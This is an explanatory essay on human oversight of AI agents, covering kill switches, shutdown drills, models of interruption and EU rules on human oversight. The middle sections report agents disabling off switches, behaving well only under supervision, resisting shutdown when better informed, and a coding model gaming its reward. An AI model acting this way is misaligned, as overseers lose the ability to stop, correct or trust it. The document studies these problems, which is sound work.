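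A false alarm can do real damage if the payments it stops include staff wages. An outsider who knew the trigger could even set it off deliberately by sending the company duplicate invoices. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, raises the same difficulty in automated cyber defence, warning that defenders who copy attackers' use of AI agents risk breaking things. He calls for more research on how to prove that supposedly low-risk automatic actions really are.

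The agents must not be able to change the trigger. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls, so the software that stops them should run separately and use permissions they don't have. People still choose the threshold, check what the agents have already sent out and decide when to restart. This is the same division of work as in an automatic market halt, but a company's agents may be spread across more kinds of service, with no exchange that can stop them all.

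### Limiting what the agents can reach

A company can also limit the possible damage in advance. If the invoice agents can draw only on a bank account holding £10,000, the company cannot lose more than that before someone adds money, however fast the agents act and even if nobody notices. Neither a speed limit nor an automatic trigger guarantees a maximum loss.

The balance would be impractical for this company, though. It pays out £1 million a day, so someone would have to approve 100 top-ups a day, or about one every five minutes over eight hours. Top-ups would become another approval gate, and the person would probably soon stop checking what the money was for.

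Narrower limits would be less disruptive. The accounting system could block a second payment on the same invoice number, which would have prevented the duplicate payments. The company could also bar the agents from changing suppliers' bank details and let them pay only known suppliers. Those limits would not have prevented the duplicates, but the money would have gone only to businesses that the company knows and can ask to return it.

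The NCSC recommends the same approach for networks, with access denied by default and only necessary connections allowed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, suggests that organisations also consider reducing or removing repetitive, low-value tasks, because this may be less risky than giving them to an agent. An NCSC blog post republished by New Business advises starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. Such limits take work to set up, and a company that follows this advice strictly gives up much of the benefit it wanted from agents.

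Limits on reach can also fail, as one did in July when it was supposed to keep OpenAI's test agents off the internet. The NCSC therefore recommends several layers of isolation. Limiting reach still seems the best place to start, because it is the only one of these measures that can cap the damage from a fault nobody has noticed. An automatic trigger can then catch some of what the limits allow, and the company can reserve delays for actions it cannot reverse. The person then does most of their work before the agents start, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, but someone still has to revise the limits as the agents' tasks change.

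### Shutdown drills

No AI company or government agency appears to have published results from a timed drill of shutting down many agents at once. Companies therefore have no measured failure rate for such a shutdown, like the one the HSE uses for an operator's response to a safety alarm. California's proposed demonstration could produce one, but only if it tests more than the shutdown button itself. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the organisations that would verify a kill switch.

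The invoice company could run a drill with a test bank and false invoices. Testers would introduce a fault without telling the finance staff when, then record how long the staff took to notice it, when they pressed stop and when the last payment settled. The time between the stop and the last payment matters most, because a dashboard may show that the agents have stopped while the bank is still processing their instructions. The testers would also check whether the old access keys still worked, look for sub-agents still running, and restart the system to see whether it paid anyone twice.

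One successful drill would not prove much. If a shutdown fails one time in ten, a company has a 90% chance of passing one drill and about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. The company would also need to repeat the drill after connecting its agents to a new service, since earlier drills would not have tested the shutdown with that service.

Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised to develop ways of responding to incidents with AI agents, including how to contain them. Published drills would help with that work.

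### Stopping at once or winding down

If nobody intervenes, agents normally carry on until they finish or reach a limit. Under OpenAI's rule, they stop after a severe alert unless someone intervenes. A person or a program can trigger the shutdown, but in the plans described here people decide when the agents may resume.

An emergency shutdown only stops the agents. A company might prefer to tell them to finish the current payment, start no others and list what they have sent. This would avoid half-recorded payments, but it would be steering, and the steering would be automated if a program gave the instruction on the staff's behalf. It also relies on the agents to follow the instruction when the company has reason to doubt they will. The company could give them a minute to wind down and then cut their access regardless, though in the invoice example they could make up to six more wrong payments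 in that time. If it suspects that the agents are working around their limits, it should cut their access immediately and sort out the records afterwards.

A shutdown can also last for a longer or shorter time than the person intended. A revoked key stays revoked until someone issues a new one, and a state order in California would last until officials or a court lifted it. But stopping the agents does not remove the fault or empty their queues. If the finance staff restart the invoice agents before correcting the update and deleting the 30 drafts, the third agent will send those payments within five minutes.

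## Mathematical models of interruption

An emergency stop works only if the agents do nothing to prevent it. An agent that maximises a score may have a reason to prevent a stop, because it cannot add to its score once someone switches it off. Researchers have built mathematical models of when an agent does better by accepting a stop, what it learns from being stopped, and when it will ask a person before acting. The models simplify heavily, but they show what a company assumes about its supervisors and training methods when it relies on an override.

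### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it does not know how much the action is worth to her.

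Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, the robot's options have these expected values:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

switch off: 0

wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Waiting beats the next best option by 6 because the person lets the action through only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ (delta) and treat it as the robot's incentive to leave its off switch working. They prove that if the person judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. If the robot is certain of the action's value, Δ is zero because the robot gains nothing from her decision.

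Real supervisors make mistakes. Let e be the probability that she approves a bad action and d the probability that she blocks a good one. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − d) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6(1 − d) − 8e

| Supervisor | e | d | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Misses half the bad actions | 0.5 | 0 | +2 |
| Misses three-quarters of them | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
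| Approves everything | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If she never blocks a good action, waiting is better than switching off as long as e is below 0.75. This is a low standard, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved about 86% of dangerous commands, would not meet it. Even if they had approved every harmless command, waiting for them would be worth about −0.9 at these payoffs, so the robot should switch itself off instead of asking. If a supervisor approved every action, waiting for her would be worth the same as having no supervisor.

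Suppose the action is good with probability 0.9, so that acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7, while waiting is worth 9(1 − d) − 2e. If an inattentive supervisor blocks no good actions, waiting is never worse than acting, because the few actions she stops are all bad. But if a supervisor stops every bad action and also blocks more than 22% of the good ones, waiting is worse than acting. In this model, then, a generally reliable robot has a reason to bypass an overly cautious supervisor but not an inattentive one, even though the inattentive supervisor stops so few bad actions that the switch is nearly useless. The model ignores any loss from delay, which would give the robot a reason to bypass the inattentive supervisor too.

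Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's willingness to approve an action rises with its true value, and C is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. Uncertainty (a large σ²) favours waiting if her decisions respond to the action's value. A strong expectation in either direction (a large |μ|) makes waiting less worthwhile.

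Designers cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful. They also may not want everyone to be able to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot could treat a competent adult like the toddler. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the goal more narrowly, as an agent that does not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. A designer could then exclude toddlers in advance, without leaving the car to decide which passengers to obey.

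### How a stop becomes a lesson

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but many systems keep learning after each decision. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours actions that lead to more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how interruptions can distort this process.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. A trip outside therefore averages 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. The person meant only to keep the robot out of the rain, but the stops also steered its behavior because it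 learned from them as if they were part of the job.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received, r, plus the value of the next situation, s′. They multiply that value by a discount γ (gamma), a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The methods differ in how they value the next situation:

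Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the estimate for the action that actually comes next)

Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing in itself, and the task ends after one job. With Q-learning, the estimated value of going outside is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot keeps going out. With Sarsa, the estimate also includes the trips on which the person forces the robot to stop. It is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, so the robot stays in.

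Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, no matter how often people interrupt it. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa does not, but a small change gives it the property. After an interruption, the modified program updates its estimate with the action it would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

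The conditions are demanding. The program must record the stop as an action it took, not as something that happened to it. If engineers log each rainy trip as a failed attempt to carry a box, Q-learning also assigns going outside a value of 0.45. The reward must already be correct. The proof for Q-learning covers only a finite number of situations, each reachable from the others.

The program must also keep trying every action in every situation, which it cannot do if a person always stops it in the same place. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the program sometimes ignore the button during learning, but raise the probability of a stop towards 1 over time. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, with its constant set to 1, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer, but the program then learns more slowly about the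 situations in which people stop it. Few companies would accept an emergency stop designed to fail sometimes, so the guarantee suits frequent minor corrections better than emergencies.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test environments. In one, a program can reach its goal more reliably by first pressing a button that disables interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) ran four methods on a version of this test in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They also built a test in which a supervisor checks the program in simulation before letting it do the real task. The reward has a flaw that the program can exploit in both the simulation and the real task. In the real task, the program earns 2 for doing the task as intended and 3 for exploiting the flaw. If it exploits the flaw in the supervised simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program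 gets −3. Exploiting the flaw in an unsupervised simulation earns 1.

| Method | Disables the off switch? | What it does under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Exploits the flaw openly and gets −3 |
| Sarsa, using the action it would have chosen | No | Exploits the flaw openly and gets −3 |
| Sarsa, using the action that occurred | Yes | Avoids the supervised task and gets 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Behaves well in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality and gets 3 |

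Evolution strategies try many variations of a program and favour those that score best, so they reward any way of getting around the supervisor, including deception. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest scorers may be the best, because they exploit the reward openly and the supervisor can see that it is wrong. But a method that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself. In another test, the same two methods drank whisky for a small reward, although it made many of their later moves random.

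### Training on approvals and corrections

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a model towards behaviour that earned more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists these methods among those that are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method of this general kind could easily be made safely interruptible.

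Some methods deliberately learn from interruptions instead of ignoring them. *RLIF* (2023) gives a negative reward to whatever action led a person to intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also treats the absence of an intervention as evidence that a robot is doing well. Both make good use of scarce human attention, but a stop contains little information because it rules out one action without identifying a better one.

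Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated spacecraft. The supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A program trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. The same training worked well when only the right behaviour could avoid interventions. Pronovost and colleagues propose keeping the program close to an earlier version that had partly learned to land, and using the stops only to correct it.

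*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar case in a commercial product. The coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. To an outside observer, the questions would have looked like healthy caution, so an increase in an agent's questions is not by itself evidence of better oversight.

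Deleting the interrupted sessions doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias, and Cursor ran into a related one when it originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples could not count against it.

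In the refund shop, the supervisor can check only one refund in twenty. If the shop trains its models on her vetoes, the training will penalise at most 5% of the bad refunds, even if she makes no mistakes. If the training also treats her silence as approval, it will reward the other 95%. Her silence is evidence of approval only for the refunds she checked. The models could reduce vetoes by proposing better refunds, but also by proposing ones that are hard to check.

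Companies already collect this kind of record. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on data from users of Copilot's individual plans unless they opted out. The change did not affect Copilot's business plans. The data include outputs that users accepted or modified, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*.

*Trial without Error* (2017) goes furthest in replacing the human with a program. For four and a half hours, a human watched programs learn three video games, including Pong, and blocked every catastrophic move. A second program then learned to imitate those blocks and took over, since nobody could watch the 100 million steps that training might take. Human override without automated steering excludes this kind of standing rule. In one game, the blocking program was also not robust against a player that worked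 to get past it.

### The oversight game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, an AI system that no longer changes proposes an action. A control layer around it, which is the agent in the game, chooses whether to act alone ("play") or defer to the person ("ask"). At the same time, the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

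| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the system down |

A person who oversees while the agent plays cannot stop it. Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded that power to study what would lead an agent to ask when nobody can force it to. Like a robotaxi's remote assistant, the person can intervene only when the software refers a decision to her.

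Their main theorem concerns the total future reward that the agent and the person can expect, V_A and V_H. It assumes that both contain a shared part, Φ (phi):

V_A = Φ + X_A

V_H = Φ + X_H

X_A depends only on the person's choices and X_H only on the agent's, so neither side can change its own X. Game theorists call this structure a potential game. The theorem also assumes that X_H does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these assumptions, whenever playing is at least as good for the agent as asking, it is at least as good for the person too.

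To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent gains 2 by switching from asking to playing. Its X_A has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 2. The person also gains 2, plus any change in X_H, which is not negative under the second assumption. If she valued being asked at 3, X_H would fall by 3, she would lose 1 overall, and the theorem would not apply.

Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* says the work ensures that an agent's drive for independence never comes at the person's expense. The theorem is narrower, because it only compares playing with asking, given how the person currently behaves. If the person always trusts the agent, asking her about the action worth −2 on average changes nothing and wastes her time. Playing is therefore better for both, as the theorem predicts, even though the action does more harm than good.

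Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and a small one for each question and each check. The theorem is then true by definition, since whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. Overman and Bayati prove more usefully that, in this case, if any safe way of working together exists, some safe way requires the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight further by changing its own behaviour without losing safety.

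The researchers first tested the idea in a small grid world. A program had learned an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers then put lava across it in three places. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and, when consulted, picked a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the program consulted the overseer near the lava, the overseer stepped in, and the program reached the goal without touching lava. The rates at which the program asked and the overseer stepped in both fell from about half of the steps at the start to 28% at the end.

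The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but does not say when the access should end. One copy of a language model played the agent and another played the "human", and the researchers trained them separately. On 30 tasks kept out of training, the agent asked at about 99% of the risky steps and 4% of the safe ones, and the simulated human behaved almost identically.

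These results are less striking than they look. Before training, both models intervened at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so training mainly reduced their interventions at safe steps. Their prompts told them to intervene when a task was ambiguous, and the descriptions of risky steps often stated what was missing. Whenever the agent asked and the "human" oversaw, the simulation guaranteed a safe next step, which corresponds to e = 0 in the off-switch example. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that tests with real people have yet to be done.

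### Fallible people, unknown payoffs and several agents

The most common objection is that people do not judge rationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) answers part of this objection by working out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors. That choice depends on only five statistics, and the calculation with e and d above is a simple case. But someone still has to supply the error rates, and those rates will change if Mitchell and colleagues are right that supervising agents wears down the supervisor.

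According to Overman and Bayati's summary, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent that shares a rational person's goals can still have reason to resist shutdown when it has information the person lacks. For example, an invoice agent may have read a supplier's final warning that the finance employee has not seen. If the agent expects her to block the payment by mistake, it does better by not asking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a different basis for accepting shutdown, a penalty on any move that permanently removes future options, including disabling the off switch. The penalty does not require the agent to be uncertain about what people want. This seems safer than relying on that uncertainty, because it shrinks as the agent learns.

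The models also depend on strong assumptions about payoffs. The off-switch robot's beliefs have to be roughly right, and its only source of information has to be the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The oversight game's shared reward requires designers to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. A designer with a complete list could have software block those actions, as a broker's hard block does. The best reply is that designers need the list only during training, and the trained models did well on tasks that were not in their training.

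Overman and Bayati also bound the harm when the two rewards are not identical. If each differs from a common reward by at most κ (kappa) per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent can leave the person worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This limit is 40 when γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.1, the penalty for one question in the grid world. The penalty for stepping into lava was 50, so even with a small difference in rewards, the guarantee permits almost as much harm as the accident it should prevent.

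All three models have one agent. When several agents learn together, interrupting one changes what the others experience, so the others can learn from interruptions that weren't directed at them. If the refund supervisor often pauses the critic model after it returns a draft, the drafting model may learn to write drafts that the critic returns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends Orseau and Armstrong's definition to such groups. It gives sufficient conditions for safe interruptibility when agents observe one another's actions. Agents that learn independently need something more, such as a way to detect interruptions and exclude those moments from their learning.

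Overman and Bayati leave the case of several agents to future work, though they expect potential games to extend to it. One obstacle is that agents that share a supervisor compete for her time. During the San Francisco power cut, each robotaxi's question was reasonable on its own but delayed the answers to the others. Some potential games describe users competing for a shared resource, such as drivers on a road, so they may also cover a queue of agents. Such a model would have to include a supervisor who becomes slower or less careful as the queue grows, which none of the models here does.

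### An override that goes into the training data

Suppose the refund supervisor vetoes a payment and the shop later uses the record of her veto to train its models. If she had done nothing, the refund would have gone out, as before, but the training might also have counted her silence as approval.

The veto stopped only one payment, but training on it steers the models in a direction she did not choose, since she never said what they should do instead. The effect also outlasts the payment and reaches customers she has never dealt with. She could read and delete a written rule, but this lesson is spread across a model's internal settings, so the shop would have to retrain the model or return to an older version to remove it.

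A person made the veto, but a program converted it into a reward and changed the models' behaviour. This is automated steering, even if every example came from a human decision. Staff can still review the result, as Cursor does by testing each new version before releasing it. These tests can show that a model has become worse overall, but not what it learned from the supervisor. If the shop kept her vetoes out of training and she rewrote the models' instructions herself, the shop would learn more slowly from her corrections, but she would know what each new rule was.

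## What law and company rules require of a human overseer

A company can usually decide for itself whether to have a supervisor and whether to train its models on her vetoes. But the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will soon require human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). The law would probably not cover the refund shop, but it would cover a bank that used similar software to refuse loans.

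### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

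The article then lists five things an overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the overseer works for a bank whose AI system estimates how likely loan applicants are to repay.

Under clause (a), she must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. If the provider trained it mostly on data about people with permanent jobs, she should know that its estimates for freelancers are less reliable.

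Clause (b) requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, because people can know about a risk and still act carelessly. In the survey of developers who use coding agents, those who worried more about unsafe commands did not approve commands more carefully.

Clause (c) requires the overseer to be able to interpret the output correctly. If the system gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, that means about seven in ten people with similar records would repay. The figure leaves out anything the bank never recorded, such as a job the applicant starts next month.

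Clause (d) lets the overseer decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. How much a reversal achieves depends on the output, since the bank can later lend to someone it turned down but a hospital cannot undo an operation.

Under clause (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters because a stopped machine can still do harm. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, a stationary robotaxi held up an ambulance.

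None of these clauses requires the overseer to review every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties under the Act, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. That is a fair reading of the five clauses, though the last paragraph of Article 14 is stricter.

One rule covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10 of them. About one would get past both checkers if their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 10 could if the same blurred images mislead both.

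The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because a false match in police or border work can lead to an arrest.

### What the article leaves open

By default, no one acts on a biometric match until two people confirm it. Article 14 sets no default for other systems, so the bank may either send refusals unless the overseer objects or hold them until she signs.

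Most of the interventions Article 14 lists stop the system or replace one output, though the power to "intervene in the operation" is broad enough to include new instructions. The article has no rule on whether an intervention's effects may last, so it does not prevent a provider from training the system on the overseer's corrections. It requires that people be able to intervene but does not bar programs from intervening too, so a bank could comply and still install software that adjusts the system on the overseer's behalf.

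### Who appoints the overseer, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a serious enough risk. Otherwise, it may organise the oversight as it likes.

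The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) objects that people keep such competence by doing the work, which the AI now does instead. This applies Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to the law. If a bank appoints an experienced loan officer as overseer in 2027, she could be much less capable by 2032 unless the bank also has her assess some applications without the system.

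The EU originally planned to apply these rules from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them:

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
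| Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two main dates. The delay came largely because two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, did not finish the technical standards by August 2025, as the Commission had asked. The standards are voluntary, but without them companies have little guidance on how to comply, and authorities have little on what to check.

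Under the rule for older systems, a private bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply with Article 14. The 2026 regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, and only have to take measures to support that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems must still give their overseers the necessary training.

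### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It seems a company could easily avoid this rule by having a person sign whatever the computer produces.

The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* made that escape harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

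The court disagreed and held that the score itself was an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every loan when the score was too low. The court also saw a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the scoring worked.

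Article 22 therefore prohibits such a score unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. The prohibition applies even if she never invokes it. Where one of these exceptions applies, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The National Law Review notes that the Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

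The court gave more weight to the score's influence than to the lender's formal power to refuse. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. A court might rule differently on a lender that often departed from the scores. The court set no threshold for how often a lender's decisions could agree with the scores, and a high rate of agreement would not by itself show that nobody was checking, as is also true of coding agents' permission prompts.

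The case also involved two separate companies, so it did not settle whether a bank's decision is automated if its employee nearly always follows the bank's own score. The law may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that the EU was still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR.

### A credit refusal under both laws

Suppose that in 2028 Ana applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's new AI system gives her a 55% chance of repaying because it has linked her to an unpaid €2,000 bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. The bank refuses nearly everyone below 80%. A loan officer opens the file, sees the score and signs the refusal a minute later.

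Under Article 22, the score probably counts as the decision, even with the loan officer's signature, because the bank draws strongly on it. The agency may produce the score only if an exception applies. If one does, Ana can ask for meaningful information about how the agency reached the score and have a person there review her case. Once she explains that the unpaid bill is not hers, that person can correct the record. But she has to suspect a mistake first, and the refusal stands until someone corrects it.

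The AI Act would address the same mistake through oversight of the whole system. The agency runs the system itself, so it is probably the deployer and has to appoint the overseer. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, the deployer of a credit-rating system must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must cover the planned human oversight. An overseer who notices that the system matches people by name alone can have the agency fix it for everyone, even if she never sees Ana's file.

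| | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the human check? | Ana, by contesting the score | The agency, by appointing an overseer |
| What does the person look at? | Ana's case | The system and whichever scores she selects |
| What happens if nobody looks? | The refusal stands | The refusal stands |

If the bank ran the system itself, it would be the deployer and would need its own overseer. As a financial institution, it could meet the duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules that already apply to banks. In either case, the deployer would have to tell Ana that it was using a high-risk system to help make decisions about her.

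### Testing Baum and Laux's claim

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer outside the loop may protect people better than the person in the loop that Article 22 seems to call for. The person in the loop might just sign what the computer produces, whereas Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Baum and Laux cite a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which found that giving decision-makers algorithmic risk scores can make their decisions worse or less fair, even when the choice is theirs to make.

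An example with invented numbers shows what the claim depends on. Suppose a credit system refuses 1,000 people a month, 50 of them wrongly. A formal approver spends one minute on each refusal and catches 10% of the mistakes. An overseer outside the loop spends ten minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen refusals, which takes the same total time (16 hours and 40 minutes), and catches 80% of the mistakes in the sample.

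approver: 50 × 10% = 5 refusals corrected

overseer: 5 mistakes in the sample × 80% = 4 refusals corrected

The overseer does slightly worse than the approver on individual cases, although she is eight times as good at spotting a mistake. Her advantage is that she can find a fault behind many mistakes and have it fixed. If 30 of the 50 mistakes have the same cause, such as matching people by name, she will probably see two or three of them in her sample. Once the agency fixes the fault, she has prevented 30 wrong refusals every month. The approver might see the same pattern, but with one minute per file she is unlikely to recognise it.

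The comparison is also between a good overseer and a bad approver. A well-prepared approver who spent ten minutes on every refusal, with the same 80% catch rate, would correct 40 of the 50. That would take about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job. Many banks could afford this for mortgages, though perhaps not for small online loans.

Baum and Laux's claim is therefore right about faults that affect many people, provided that the overseer can change the system as well as reverse single outputs. The claim is weaker for a rare mistake that affects only one applicant, who may do better with her own right to contest the decision. Even with a good overseer, refusals that go out without a person's contribution are still automated, so the bank needs an exception under Article 22.

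Baum and Laux acknowledge that being outside the loop does not guarantee an overseer's independence. They describe an intensive-care doctor who oversees an AI warning system for so long that she comes to recognise danger as it does, even when she overrides it. An overseer at a credit agency could similarly come to assess freelancers as the system does. Baum and Laux suggest showing overseers where their judgment differs from independent benchmarks, and adding another, higher-level overseer who takes no part in daily decisions.

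### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

The EU's rules give powers to people, and a company that trains models can also write rules for how its models should respond to those people. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced a team to build highly capable systems that remain subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

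In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft places human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to let a task fail if it cannot complete it within the rules.

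Suppose an invoice agent has to pay 100 suppliers by 5 p.m., but its access key expires after the eightieth payment. Under these rules, it should leave the other 20 unpaid, even if it could find another employee's key and finish. Some suppliers would be annoyed, but the company's staff could still trust that an expired key stops payments.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. So far the code is a statement of intent, and as seen in the models of interruption, a system can learn something other than what its designers meant. Microsoft can also revise its own code, whereas a bank cannot revise Article 14.

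A duty to accept shutdown doesn't establish who may give a model a new direction. The individual user, the company using the model and Microsoft might all want to redirect it, and they might disagree. A program could also give instructions in a person's name, like the software that rewrote the refund models' instructions to match the supervisor's past vetoes. A model that followed such instructions would arguably still be putting human control first, since a person chose the software. To rule out automated steering, a code would need a further rule, for example that only named people may change a model's goals and that a program may pass on their instructions but not write its own.

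### Oversight as an excuse

The strongest criticism of oversight rules is that they can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, yet the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it.

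In the credit example, a regulator might reject a system that wrongly refused 50 people a month, but allow it once the bank added a formal approver. If the approver corrects five of those refusals, the other 45 people each month are worse off than if the regulator had rejected the system and the bank had found a better one. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the related question of whether required oversight leads people to trust AI more than they should.

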